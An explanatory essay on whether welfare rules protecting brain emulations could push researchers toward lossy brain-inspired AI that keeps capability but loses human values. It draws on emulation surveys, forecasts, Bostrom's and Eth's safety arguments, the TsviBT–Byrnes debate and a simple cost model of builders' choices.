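# Would welfare rules for brain emulation push researchers toward looser brain-inspired AI?

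## Emulations, brain-inspired models and the question about welfare rules

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a brain's parts and their interactions in software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Nobody has achieved this for any animal, though partial models of worms, flies and fish exist. A good enough copy might be able to suffer, so some people have proposed rules to protect it. Those rules could have the unwanted side effect of pushing researchers toward AI that is only loosely inspired by the brain.

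A future laboratory might study how a mouse finds its way through a maze, hoping to use the answer in robots. If it built a faithful emulation of a mouse brain, it would fall under a welfare rule, meaning a law, funding condition or professional norm that limits research to protect systems that may be sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). The laboratory would have to seek approval for its experiments and justify any distress they might cause. It could instead copy the layout of only a few navigation circuits and train the resulting network like any other software, without seeking approval. If that network steered the robot nearly as well, the second project would be much more attractive.

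The choice between a faithful emulation and a looser brain-inspired model seems to matter little for mice, which have no human values to lose, but it matters more for humans. Some people want emulations precisely because a faithful copy would keep a person's values. Researchers who had learned to reproduce only a mouse's navigation and leave out the rest might take the same approach with human brains.

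### What counts as an emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the word to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of detail.

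Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a stricter definition. Suppose a system with input I and state x updates by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule up to a relabelling of states. This definition is hard to apply to brains, because they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until any copy diverges from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed a weaker test, which requires the model's error to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Under this test, an emulated mouse may turn left where the real one turned right, as long as the real one might also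 have turned left.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If the model is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

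Writers use the term "brain simulator" more loosely outside the definitions. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that large language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, but in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) calls them brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. For the question about welfare rules, what a system is called matters less than how it was made. Today's language models are de novo AI, meaning that engineers designed and trained them without copying a brain.

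A wide range of systems falls between de novo AI and faithful emulation. A lossy brain-inspired model takes some structure or algorithms from brains and drops or replaces the rest, as the maze network does. People in this debate often call such systems neuromorphic AI, meaning AI loosely based on how the brain works, though elsewhere "neuromorphic" refers to brain-like computer chips. A partial brain emulation is an emulation of some parts or aspects of a brain, or the methods for making one. Sandberg and Bostrom counted neuromorphic engineering "based on partial results" among the benefits of emulation research, with AI as one of its uses, but under the hypothesis about welfare rules, something close to this benefit is a danger.

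### The dimensions of fidelity

A model can be faithful to the brain in one respect and crude in another. Zanichelli and colleagues score connectivity, neuron accuracy, plasticity, personality and several other properties separately. Five groups of properties matter most here.

| Dimension | Crude end | Faithful end |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial connections | A complete connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them) with verified synapses |
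| Neuron dynamics | Simple units that do not fire spikes | Neurons with several compartments and fast internal processes |
| Plasticity (the changes by which a brain learns and remembers) | Fixed connections | Connections that strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear |
| Emotional and bodily circuits | No chemical modulation and no body | Interacting modulator systems with feedback, linked to a body |
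| Identity of one individual | No personality traits | The memories, skills and character of a particular brain |

The scale in the 2025 survey has no row for emotion. The closest row is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole populations of neurons respond. Most current models don't include neuromodulation.

A brain model can be faithful in some respects and not in others. In 2024, as Schons recounts, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest brain model so far, simulating all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. But the model's wiring is largely guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan of one of the researchers that was far too coarse to show single cells, and its neurons have on average 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than real ones.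 A well-known fruit fly model uses the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons but cannot learn. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were absent from every model.

A frozen emulation lacks plasticity, meaning that its connections stay fixed. It may respond convincingly over a short span, but it cannot form a memory or change its mind. An emulation that is faithful in the sense that matters for human values has to keep the original's learning, feelings and values over long periods.

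A model can capture something of a person's identity without the other features in the table, and vice versa. The diary model has a trace of one person's character but none of the brain's machinery. Schons expects the first real emulations to be generic, because scientists will need to pool data from many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier ranked a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of typical human behaviour and learning, below an "individual" one, which keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills. A generic human emulation might well have human feelings, but it would not have the character of a trusted person its makers had chosen.

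No one knows how much detail a faithful emulation can omit before it becomes a lossy model. Every emulation omits something, if only the positions of individual atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom's key assumption is that at some scale the finer detail stops mattering for behaviour, just as someone who knows a chip's logic can ignore its electronics. Participants at their 2007 workshop mostly guessed that the necessary detail lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells, but a few expected less detail to be enough and a few thought that protein structure might matter. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, in which 70.5% placed long-term memory mainly in connections and their strengths, but there was no consensus on which specific features or scale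 a copy would have to capture. Laboratories could therefore disagree about whether a given model is a faithful emulation or a lossy one, and neither side could yet prove the other wrong.

### Why a faithful emulation might need protection

The usual argument, as given in *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, is that human beings matter morally because of their mental states, an emulation would reproduce the computations that give rise to those states, and so tormenting an emulation would be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a person. This argument needs functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works rather than what it is made of. As the post acknowledges, anyone who believes that experience requires living tissue will reject that premise. The philosopher and emulation researcher Anders Sandberg reasons similarly about animals. In Live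 Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he compares pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse with pinching a real one, and finds the same cruel impulse in both. Sandberg (2016), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. This uncertainty is enough to motivate a rule, since a laboratory could run an emulation of a suffering mouse thousands of times.

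However, functionalism does not rule out welfare concerns about lossy models. The same post reasons from emulation to language models, which represent emotions in a pattern resembling the human one, arranged by how pleasant and how intense they are. It treats that pattern as necessary but not sufficient for moral standing, though one commenter replied that it assumes the necessity without showing it. Either way, a simplified mouse network could conceivably feel something too, and a rule written only for "emulations" would not cover it.

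### The hypothesis in four links

Some people want human emulation to come before other advanced AI because a faithful copy of a person would already have human values, whereas engineers have to instil them in a machine designed from scratch. Schons took up the subject largely for this reason but is now less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly.

For those who still hold this hope, welfare rules could backfire. The hypothesis has four links:

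1. Welfare rules would cover faithful emulations and miss lossy brain-inspired models.
2. Researchers would switch to the lossy models. This is design substitution: replacing a regulated design with an unregulated one that serves much the same purpose.
3. The lossy models would keep most of the useful capability.
4. They would lose the human values.

All four links have to hold. Someone who gave each link a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give the whole chain a 24% chance. The links also call for different kinds of evidence. The wording of a rule determines whether it covers a given model, while whether researchers switch depends on what they want. A psychiatrist who needs a brain to test drugs on has little use for a maze network, and a company that wants better robots may never have needed to emulate the whole mouse. Schons puts the cost of a first convincing mouse emulation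 at about a billion dollars, so many laboratories would choose the simplified network even without a welfare rule. Only laboratories that change their choice because of the rule count in favour of the hypothesis.

The claim about capability concerns spillover, the use of knowledge gained in emulation research to make other AI more capable. A version of this worry exists even without welfare rules. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress would mostly advance AI capabilities. The claim about values concerns value fidelity, or how far a system keeps the motives, feelings and moral dispositions of the human brain it derives from. Here the hypothesis is somewhat intuitive. If rules protect whatever can feel, the obvious way to escape them is to remove the circuits for feeling, and human concern for others may depend on those same circuits, though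 this is a guess about brains.

No one has directly tested whether welfare rules for brain emulation would push researchers toward looser brain-inspired AI. A test would need a laboratory able to build a faithful emulation, a rule that restrained it, and an available cheaper design. No such laboratory exists, so policy conclusions have to rest on indirect evidence about each step in the argument.

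### How far off human emulation is

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are de novo AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the larger survey, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. Current estimates put human brain emulation decades away.

Schons, at the optimistic end, thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could exist within three to eight years. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. Schons treats these estimates as very uncertain. The mouse could take ten years longer, the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, and the cost could be perhaps ten times higher. Schons expects AI to speed up some of the work, but says much of the rest is slow physical handling of tissue. The Allen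 Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. Its estimate is hardly independent, since one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 survey and its article quotes Schons.

Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, which ran from August to October 2024, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For the human, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These dates are rough because respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, and only 12.1% of the invited memory specialists and 7.3% of the invited computational neuroscientists replied. The question also used a strict standard, a copy whose behaviour no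 one could tell from the original's, which may explain part of the gap with Schons.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus fall in between. For Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), 173 of them collectively forecast November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. On a companion question, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), the forecast is 1%.

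If these dates are roughly right, the first emulations that welfare rules could affect will be of animals, and any lossy model the work produces will have to compete with de novo AI that is already very capable. The rules would also cover few researchers, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A change in what they build would therefore matter to AI at large only if much bigger laboratories adopted the results.

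## The argument that a partial copy of the brain is the worst case for safety

A welfare rule that steers researchers away from faithful emulations does harm only if a faithful copy would have been safer than what they build instead. People who worry about advanced AI have argued over this since at least 2009. Many of them think a complete copy of a decent person would be a fairly safe form of powerful AI, but some of these same people think nobody should try to make one because of what the attempt would produce along the way.

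### Why a faithful copy might be safe

The basic appeal of emulation is that nobody has to write human values down. A copy of a compassionate person should be compassionate for the same reasons as the original, even if its makers don't know those reasons. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) asks how anyone would otherwise explain fairness or happiness explicitly enough for a machine to act on. Eth argues that emulation would be the better first route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as smart as people in most or all respects.

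Eth argues partly that errors would matter less in an emulation. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so a slightly faulty copy might still be decent, and there is no reason to expect the same tolerance in a designed system. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies, so they could screen an emulation in a way nobody could screen an alien mind. A dangerous emulation that passed screening would be one more human-level mind among billions, none of which has taken over the world. The brain's messy architecture would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, which would give people time to stop it.

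Eth expects de novo AI to overtake emulations eventually, because a brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve it. Emulations would help most by preparing for this. If people copied intelligent, ethical individuals and ran the copies on fast hardware, the copies could work on making the later AI safe. They could also give it human feedback much faster than biological people can.

The idea that emulation would be a safer route to AGI was popular well before Eth's paper. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, agreed with it in an informal poll. Such a poll of enthusiasts is poor evidence that they were right. Salamon adds that many fast copies of an emulation could monitor less humanlike successors.

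More recently, the researcher known as davidad has presented a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about the plan that includes Anders Sandberg, says the appeal is that uploaded alignment researchers could run faster (alignment is the work of giving AI goals that people would endorse). It also suggests that an upload might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. But davidad sees about a 70% chance that the proteins in neurons' membranes will be a blocker, because the receptors at a synapse help store what a person has learned and are hard to tell apart under a microscope. A project that solved every problem except this one would produce a poor copy of the person, even with an excellent wiring diagram.

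Even a perfect copy would only be as ethical as the person copied. Eth admits that the selection of ethical people could break down if emulations became cheap labour, since employers would copy whoever was most profitable. One commenter on a later post about emulation argues that societies with great inequality of power have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that an enhanced emulation would be very powerful.

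### Bostrom's objection

In September 2014, the year he published the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 study of emulation with Sandberg, summarised the possible routes to superintelligence in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He agreed that a good enough emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought a cruder process would probably come first and yield "a distorted human-ish mind", and that even before then, researchers' efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

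Bostrom compares neuromorphic AI to cheating in an exam. A student who copies a classmate's answers doesn't have to understand the subject, and developers who copy some of the brain's methods could likewise build something intelligent that they don't understand. As Eth reports, Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three routes. It is messier than a designed system, and so harder to align, and unlike a full emulation it doesn't come with compassion built in.

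According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of *Superintelligence*, emulations might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be economically useful. If so, a company that wanted an artificial worker would have no commercial reason to increase fidelity until the emulation inherited those values, and it might stop short even without a welfare rule to discourage it from going further.

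The same chapter raises another problem for emulation-first plans, unrelated to spillover. If de novo AI will eventually be the more powerful technology, a world that develops emulations first has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but finds the overall effect unclear. Eth answers that the second transition would be much safer with emulated researchers in charge.

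Bostrom's ranking is partly out of date. In 2014, Bostrom preferred AI derived from first principles, about which its designers might prove theorems. Brute-force methods, such as evolving programs artificially, seemed undesirable to Bostrom for the same reason as neuromorphic AI, which was that they could succeed without much understanding. Today's language models belong with the brute-force methods by this standard, because they come out of enormous training runs and nobody derived their inner workings from theory. They also use neural networks and reinforcement learning, both of which Bostrom listed as things already known about how the brain works. The safety gap between de novo AI and neuromorphic AI is therefore probably narrower than it looked in 2014, which makes the ranking less useful for judging a laboratory that moves from one to the other.

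A group that met after the 2011 Singularity Summit also opposed accelerating emulation, but its deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the group's report, quotes this position as the group's "current collective best guess". The participants held it even though they gave only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. They also acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered opinions.

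One reader in that discussion doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation, arguing that simulating a neuron brings a developer no closer to intelligence than having a transistor does. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain provides a working example of how to connect them, and that some of its subsystems are simpler than the whole and so will probably be worked out first. The reply seems right that simpler subsystems will come first, but it does not show that a few of them would be of much use to an AI developer.

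### Eth's J-curve

Eth drew the argument as a graph. The horizontal axis shows an AI's similarity to the human brain, and the vertical axis shows its expected safety. A dotted line slopes downward because a more brain-like system tends to be messier and harder to align with its designers' chosen values. A dotted curve slopes upward because a system very similar to the brain already contains human values. Together they form a solid J-shaped curve, with de novo AI at the left, neuromorphic AI in the dip and whole brain emulation at the top right.

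Eth drew the graph without data on the safety of any system, and its axes have no units. The graph dips because Eth assumes that the mess accumulates steadily while the human values appear late.

An invented formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Let f be similarity to the brain, from 0 for a system with nothing in common to 1 for a perfect copy, and let

safety = 0.5 − 0.4f + 0.6f⁶

The term 0.4f is the penalty for mess. The term 0.6f⁶ is the bonus for human values, and it stays small until f is close to 1.

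| Similarity f | Penalty for mess | Bonus for human values | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.64 | 0.256 | 0.041 | 0.285 |
| 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.319 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

Safety starts at 0.50, falls to about 0.29 near f = 0.64 and ends at 0.70. It returns to 0.50 only at about f = 0.92, so a project that stopped nine-tenths of the way would have made something less safe than an AI with no resemblance to a brain. But if the bonus grew as f² instead of f⁶, the lowest point would be only about 0.43, at f = 0.33, and safety would be back to 0.50 by f = 0.67. Someone who believes in the second curve has much less reason to fear an unfinished emulation. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth, or whether safety dips at all.

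Under the formula, a rule's effect on safety also depends on what researchers build instead. Suppose a welfare rule covered everything above f = 0.8. A laboratory that stopped just short of that point would build a system with a safety score of 0.34, compared with 0.70 for a faithful copy. If it abandoned brain-based designs and built de novo AI, the score would be 0.50. The hypothesis is about the first response, but a rule could just as well produce the second.

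Eth concluded that people should speed up emulation only in ways that help it more than they help neuromorphic AI. Neuromorphic AI needs a better conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs more detail. Eth therefore favoured nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside a living brain at a finer scale than single cells, arguing that emulation is unlikely to succeed without them. Eth acknowledged that such probes would also help neuromorphic AI, so the plan depends on a guess about which would gain more.

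In Eth's scheme, a generic human brain lies somewhere between neuromorphic AI and the emulation of a particular person. If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, even a successful one would still be on the rising part of the curve.

### TsviBT's case against emulation research

In 2026 the pseudonymous writer TsviBT used a similar curve to argue against emulation research as a whole. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* replaces similarity to the brain with the share of the technical problems that researchers have solved. It argues that solving nearly all of them would be excellent, because an emulated person could become smarter and then help protect humanity from other AI, but that solving 5% to 95% would be "quite bad". TsviBT believes that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, and so counts anything that brings it closer as a serious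 harm. Readers who think extinction is unlikely will find the middle of the curve less alarming.

The argument begins with the claim that partial emulations must come first. Some of the brain's parts and processes are much easier to study than others. Regions differ in how easily instruments can reach them, and some changes in neurons take milliseconds while others take days. Researchers can also partly solve each problem. TsviBT considers it very unlikely that a project would gather no useful data for 95% of its life, while it built a scanner, and then capture the whole brain at once. The history of the field so far gives little reason to disagree. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation in this sense, so a partial emulation need not think or speak.

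TsviBT then argues that other AI developers would take over these partial results, because finding uses for pieces of intelligence is their job and they have the tools and money to do it. TsviBT concedes that AI seems to have taken little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to be worth taking from. That could be true, but it also means that a small spillover in the past would be only weak evidence against the argument.

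The part of the argument most relevant to human values is about machine learning. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of individual cells across a whole human brain will probably never be available. An emulation project will therefore have gaps, and the obvious way to fill them is to train the model until it works. TsviBT notes that two prominent fruit fly models from 2024 already set some of their parameters by training on behaviour or on a task. But it is much easier to test whether a model works than whether it works the way a human does, so filling gaps this way makes the system more capable without making it much more human. TsviBT imagines a copy that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then drifts away, because its learning rules are useful but not human.

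A project might try to avoid all this by copying the brain without trying to understand it. TsviBT accepts that this "copy only" plan is logically coherent. With a scanner that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could run the result, a team could make an emulation and learn nothing that anyone else could use. Real projects don't have such a scanner, so they would need to fill gaps by training, test small models and simplify wherever they could. Also, before a team could copy a whole brain, it could copy a small piece of cortex, which others could then train as part of an AI system. TsviBT admits to giving little argument for the claim that pure copying would fail. The point about the piece of cortex is stronger, because it holds even if pure copying would succeed.

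TsviBT rejects two other ways to avoid this risk. A frozen emulation, which can't learn, wouldn't give AI developers the brain's learning rules, but it would be of little use, perhaps no more than a modern language model. A single secret project might keep its partial results private, but TsviBT doubts it would stay secret, because the work would take many people many years.

A commenter who favours emulation proposed starting with fruit flies and mice, since an emulated mouse would not take over the world however long it ran. TsviBT replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, make it far larger and train it. The same commenter questioned why a readable brain would teach AI developers more, since they can already read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of its intelligence. This is a fair objection to the idea that developers would extract the brain's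 principles. It is a weaker objection to the risk from an enlarged mouse cortex, which they could train without understanding it.

The commenter also thought any leak hardly mattered, because AI companies are already improving their systems without brains. TsviBT's answer is the best argument in the exchange. The plan to save the world with emulations depends on an emulated person being able to do something decisive that the companies' AI cannot. If so, then shortly before the project succeeded, some of that missing ability would already be in a computer where others might get at it. An advocate who thinks emulations would be uniquely valuable therefore can't easily dismiss their components as worthless. The argument gets weaker in practice as de novo AI improves, though, because a brain then has less to add, which reduces both the danger of a partial emulation and the potential benefit of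 a complete one.

TsviBT's argument only partly supports the hypothesis about welfare rules. It supports the idea that lossy models could keep much of the brain's capability and lose its values, but it also implies that such models will appear with or without a welfare rule, because they are easier to make. The effect of a rule would then depend mainly on its timing. If it discouraged serious emulation work from the start, TsviBT would presumably approve. If it took effect only once a copy was good enough to suffer, the partial results would already be in circulation, and the rule would obstruct the complete emulation that might have justified them.

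### Byrnes's reply

In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees that a project to build true human emulations would probably do more harm than good. But Byrnes objects to judging research by that label, and argues that people should ask what a given project would reveal and what others could do with it.

Byrnes divides the brain roughly into the cortex and a "Steering Subsystem". The cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and anyone who worked out that algorithm could build something dangerous. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, including whatever makes people care about one another. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries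 at the present rate.

On this view, a complete wiring map would be good to have. It would teach AI developers little more about the cortex, which neuroscientists have already described in tens of thousands of papers. It would also show a brain that has already learned, without recording how it learned. But it could help researchers decide which of the thousands of steering groups to study first. Byrnes wants to know how those groups produce compassion so that engineers can build something similar into AI, and he thinks a map would help far more with that than with making AI more capable.

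Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. Byrnes says that even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time, so programmers who want to play Pong on new hardware reproduce the game's logic instead. If the same is true of brains, the "copy only" plan is hopeless for a more basic reason than the ones TsviBT gives.

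TsviBT was only partly persuaded. TsviBT agreed that a wiring map alone would not produce an emulation and might or might not help AI developers, but argued that people have often justified risky AI research by its safety benefits and that funders have been bad at telling the good cases from the bad. TsviBT compares this to a used-car lot that probably contains a bargain somewhere: a buyer who can't identify it should shop elsewhere. Byrnes thinks the acceptable loss of time "should be high but not infinite". Much of their disagreement is about how long people could realistically hold back dangerous AI and whether researchers could use that time well, and a better theory of the brain would not settle either question.

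If Byrnes is right, safety depends on which features of the brain a model copies, and a single measure of similarity such as Eth's doesn't show that. Two models could be equally similar to a brain overall, even if one had the cortex's way of learning but no steering groups and the other had steering groups but not the cortex's way of learning. Only the first would be both capable and indifferent to people. The mouse-inspired maze network has neither feature, so it should cause little concern. For the hypothesis to hold, a welfare rule would therefore have to do more than move researchers from faithful models to lossy ones. It would have to lead them to reproduce how the cortex learns and leave out the drives. It might do so, since the drives are an obvious place to look for a capacity to suffer. But a rule that restricted running emulations and allowed people to map preserved tissue would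 not affect the research Byrnes favours.

### Doubts about the faithful copy itself

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* disputes the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that a complete and accurate emulation would be comparatively safe. Its author wrote it with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, but describes the ideas as entirely human.

The memo's most interesting objection is to Eth's view that a brain would tolerate small errors. It distinguishes between neurons' moment-to-moment responses and the way neurons change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment responses seem robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The learning rules that govern the slower changes look much more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories,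 and a small variation in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation whose learning rules were slightly off might talk sensibly on its first day and slowly become someone else, much as a person might after years on a drug. The memo suggests that, at worst, the upload would be "effectively drunk or insane".

The author also questions how trustworthy people are to begin with. Engineers can see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time emulation is possible they will have spent much more effort on aligning and testing such models. This comparison is a little unfair to emulations, whose inner states would also be open to inspection, though nobody would yet have the tools to make sense of them. It is harder to answer the author's other point, that even a perfect copy of a good person would wake up in a situation no human has ever been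 in, and nobody knows how good people would behave there.

Making the copy smarter would add to the risk. If a common drug can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it much more, and the author expects such changes to be harder to interpret in a brain than in a system that engineers designed. The author also sees little need for an emulation as a working example of human values, because language models have already absorbed an enormous amount of human moral writing and researchers can interview living people. But these sources only provide knowledge of what people value, while the case for building emulations first has always depended on the emulation holding those values itself.

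Timing and expense also count against emulation. The author expects AGI first, probably within five to ten years, and human emulation roughly a year later, even with superintelligent help. Emulations would also cost far more to run than either people or other AI. The author puts the chance that they would be useful for safety even in principle at 10%, but admits this is a guess.

If the memo is right, the hypothesis is much weaker. A laboratory that abandoned a faithful emulation for de novo AI would lose little or no safety. One that moved to a lossy brain-inspired model might still end up in Eth's dip, but the author doubts that even a compressed emulation could compete with purpose-built AI, so few people would have a reason to use the result.

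The exception is a world that has agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. The author thinks emulations could matter there, because researchers would have time to finish them, and gives such a pause another 10% chance, assuming emulations are useful at all. Multiplied together, the two guesses give 1%. What the pause covered would then determine whether a welfare rule could backfire. If it covered brain-inspired AI, researchers could not avoid the welfare rule by building a lossy model, because the pause would forbid that too. If it covered only conventional large models, brain-inspired AI would be one of the few ways left to make progress, and a welfare rule that held back faithful emulations would make it more attractive.

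## When a welfare rule would change what researchers build

A welfare rule makes faithful emulation more expensive, but whether researchers change their plans depends on how strongly they prefer it. Those with only a slight preference may switch to looser brain-inspired AI, while those who want nothing else will either pay the extra cost or stop.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a builder can make a faithful emulation with net value F or a lossy model with net value L. Net value means everything the builder gets from a design minus everything it costs. The builder's margin is

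m = F − L

Without a welfare rule, the builder chooses the faithful design whenever m is above zero. A rule that adds a cost w to the faithful design reduces the margin to m − w, so the builder switches from faithful to lossy only if

0 < m < w

Besides any fee, w includes months of waiting for approval, the wages of whoever watches the emulation for distress, and the value of any experiments the builder has to drop. F and L can also include non-financial benefits, such as a founder's hope of living on as an upload.

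The builder's third option is to give up and do something unrelated, which is worth zero in the model. The table shows three builders facing a rule with w = 20. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Builder | F before the rule | F after the rule | L | m | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling AI labour | −10 | −30 | 40 | −50 | Builds the lossy model either way |
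| Drug-testing laboratory | 12 | −8 | 7 | 5 | Switches to the lossy model |
| Uploading project | 70 | 50 | 10 | 60 | Pays and continues |

The company wants cheap digital workers and never had a reason to copy a whole brain. Flourish may be a real company of this kind. It has raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The laboratory tests epilepsy drugs and wants to know whether a drug stops a seizure from spreading. It would learn slightly more from a faithful emulation than from a crude one, but the difference wouldn't be worth $20 million. The uploading project wants to preserve a particular person, and a lossy model wouldn't do that.

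The rule therefore changes only what the middle group builds. Doubling w to 40 would not change any other group's choice in the table, and if w were below 5, no group's choice would change. A rule's effect on design depends on how many builders have margins in the relevant range, so a strict rule could have almost no effect and a mild one a large effect. Nobody has measured these margins.

A builder in the middle group may give up instead of switching. If the laboratory's figures were F = 2 and L = −3, its margin would still be 5, but the lossy model would lose money, so the laboratory would close the project. This seems likely for many psychiatric laboratories. Schons argues that the unique advantage of emulations is that researchers can manipulate them like any computer model while keeping the biological realism of a nervous system. A laboratory that needs this realism to see how a drug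 affects mood has no obvious substitute. The uploading project could give up too. If its figures were F = 15 and L = −45, its margin would still be 60, but it couldn't afford the extra 20.

In the model, a funder could keep the original laboratory working on the emulation by paying 16 of its compliance costs. This would raise the value of its faithful option to 8, just above the lossy option's 7. Regulators could instead extend the rule to lossy models, with a compliance cost of 16. This would close the loophole, but both designs would then lose money, so the laboratory would build neither.

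Treating w as the same for everyone is a simplification. A laboratory that studies depression might have to produce something like depression in its emulation, so a welfare rule could forbid its main experiment. An uploading project would have a consenting volunteer and good reason to keep the copy comfortable, so it might find the same rule easy to follow.

### Running costs already favour lossy models

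The company's large negative margin is realistic for human emulations. The 2026 memo that questioned their value for AI safety estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or their equivalent, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Most of these chips would be needed for their memory, because a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses and the computer has to keep the state of each one in memory even when that synapse is idle.

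The memo's central estimate is that an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It might run at up to five times human speed, so work that takes a person an hour would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. These figures are rough, but even with the lowest estimate of the running cost and the highest speed, the emulation would cost 20 times as much as the professional. According to the memo, other AI would probably cost even less than the professional.

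An ordinary welfare rule would hardly matter next to these sums. If monitoring an emulation for distress cost $1,000 an hour, it would add 2.5% to the central estimate. Anyone who could afford the computing could afford the monitoring too, and the cost of computing would already have led people who wanted cheap labour to choose something else.

For a mouse emulation, though, the same $1,000 of monitoring would cost far more than the computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaflop/s (a hundred trillion calculations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. Four to seven of the chips they use for comparison would hold that much, at a few dollars per chip per hour, although the estimate does not include moving data between chips. The first mouse emulation would still be very expensive to build, but once it was shared, other laboratories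 could run copies cheaply. They would then choose between a cheap emulation with a welfare rule attached and a cheap lossy model without one. If a welfare rule ever causes much switching away from emulation, it will probably be among laboratories like these.

Cheaper computing could eventually put human emulations in a similar position. If the central estimate fell a hundredfold, an emulation running at five times human speed would cost $80 per hour of work, less than the professional costs. Eth expects abundant hardware to favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, since an emulation has to simulate more detail. If computing became that cheap, more builders would have positive margins, and a welfare rule could change more decisions. However, de novo AI would also get cheaper, and an employer who didn't need a particular person would probably still prefer it.

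### Ways to fall below a fidelity line

A welfare rule might cover only models above some level of fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues have proposed minimum requirements, for scientific purposes, for calling a model an emulation, and they call it "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. If lawmakers adopted a similar list and covered only models that met every requirement, researchers could avoid the rule by leaving one unmet, and would naturally choose the one they valued least.

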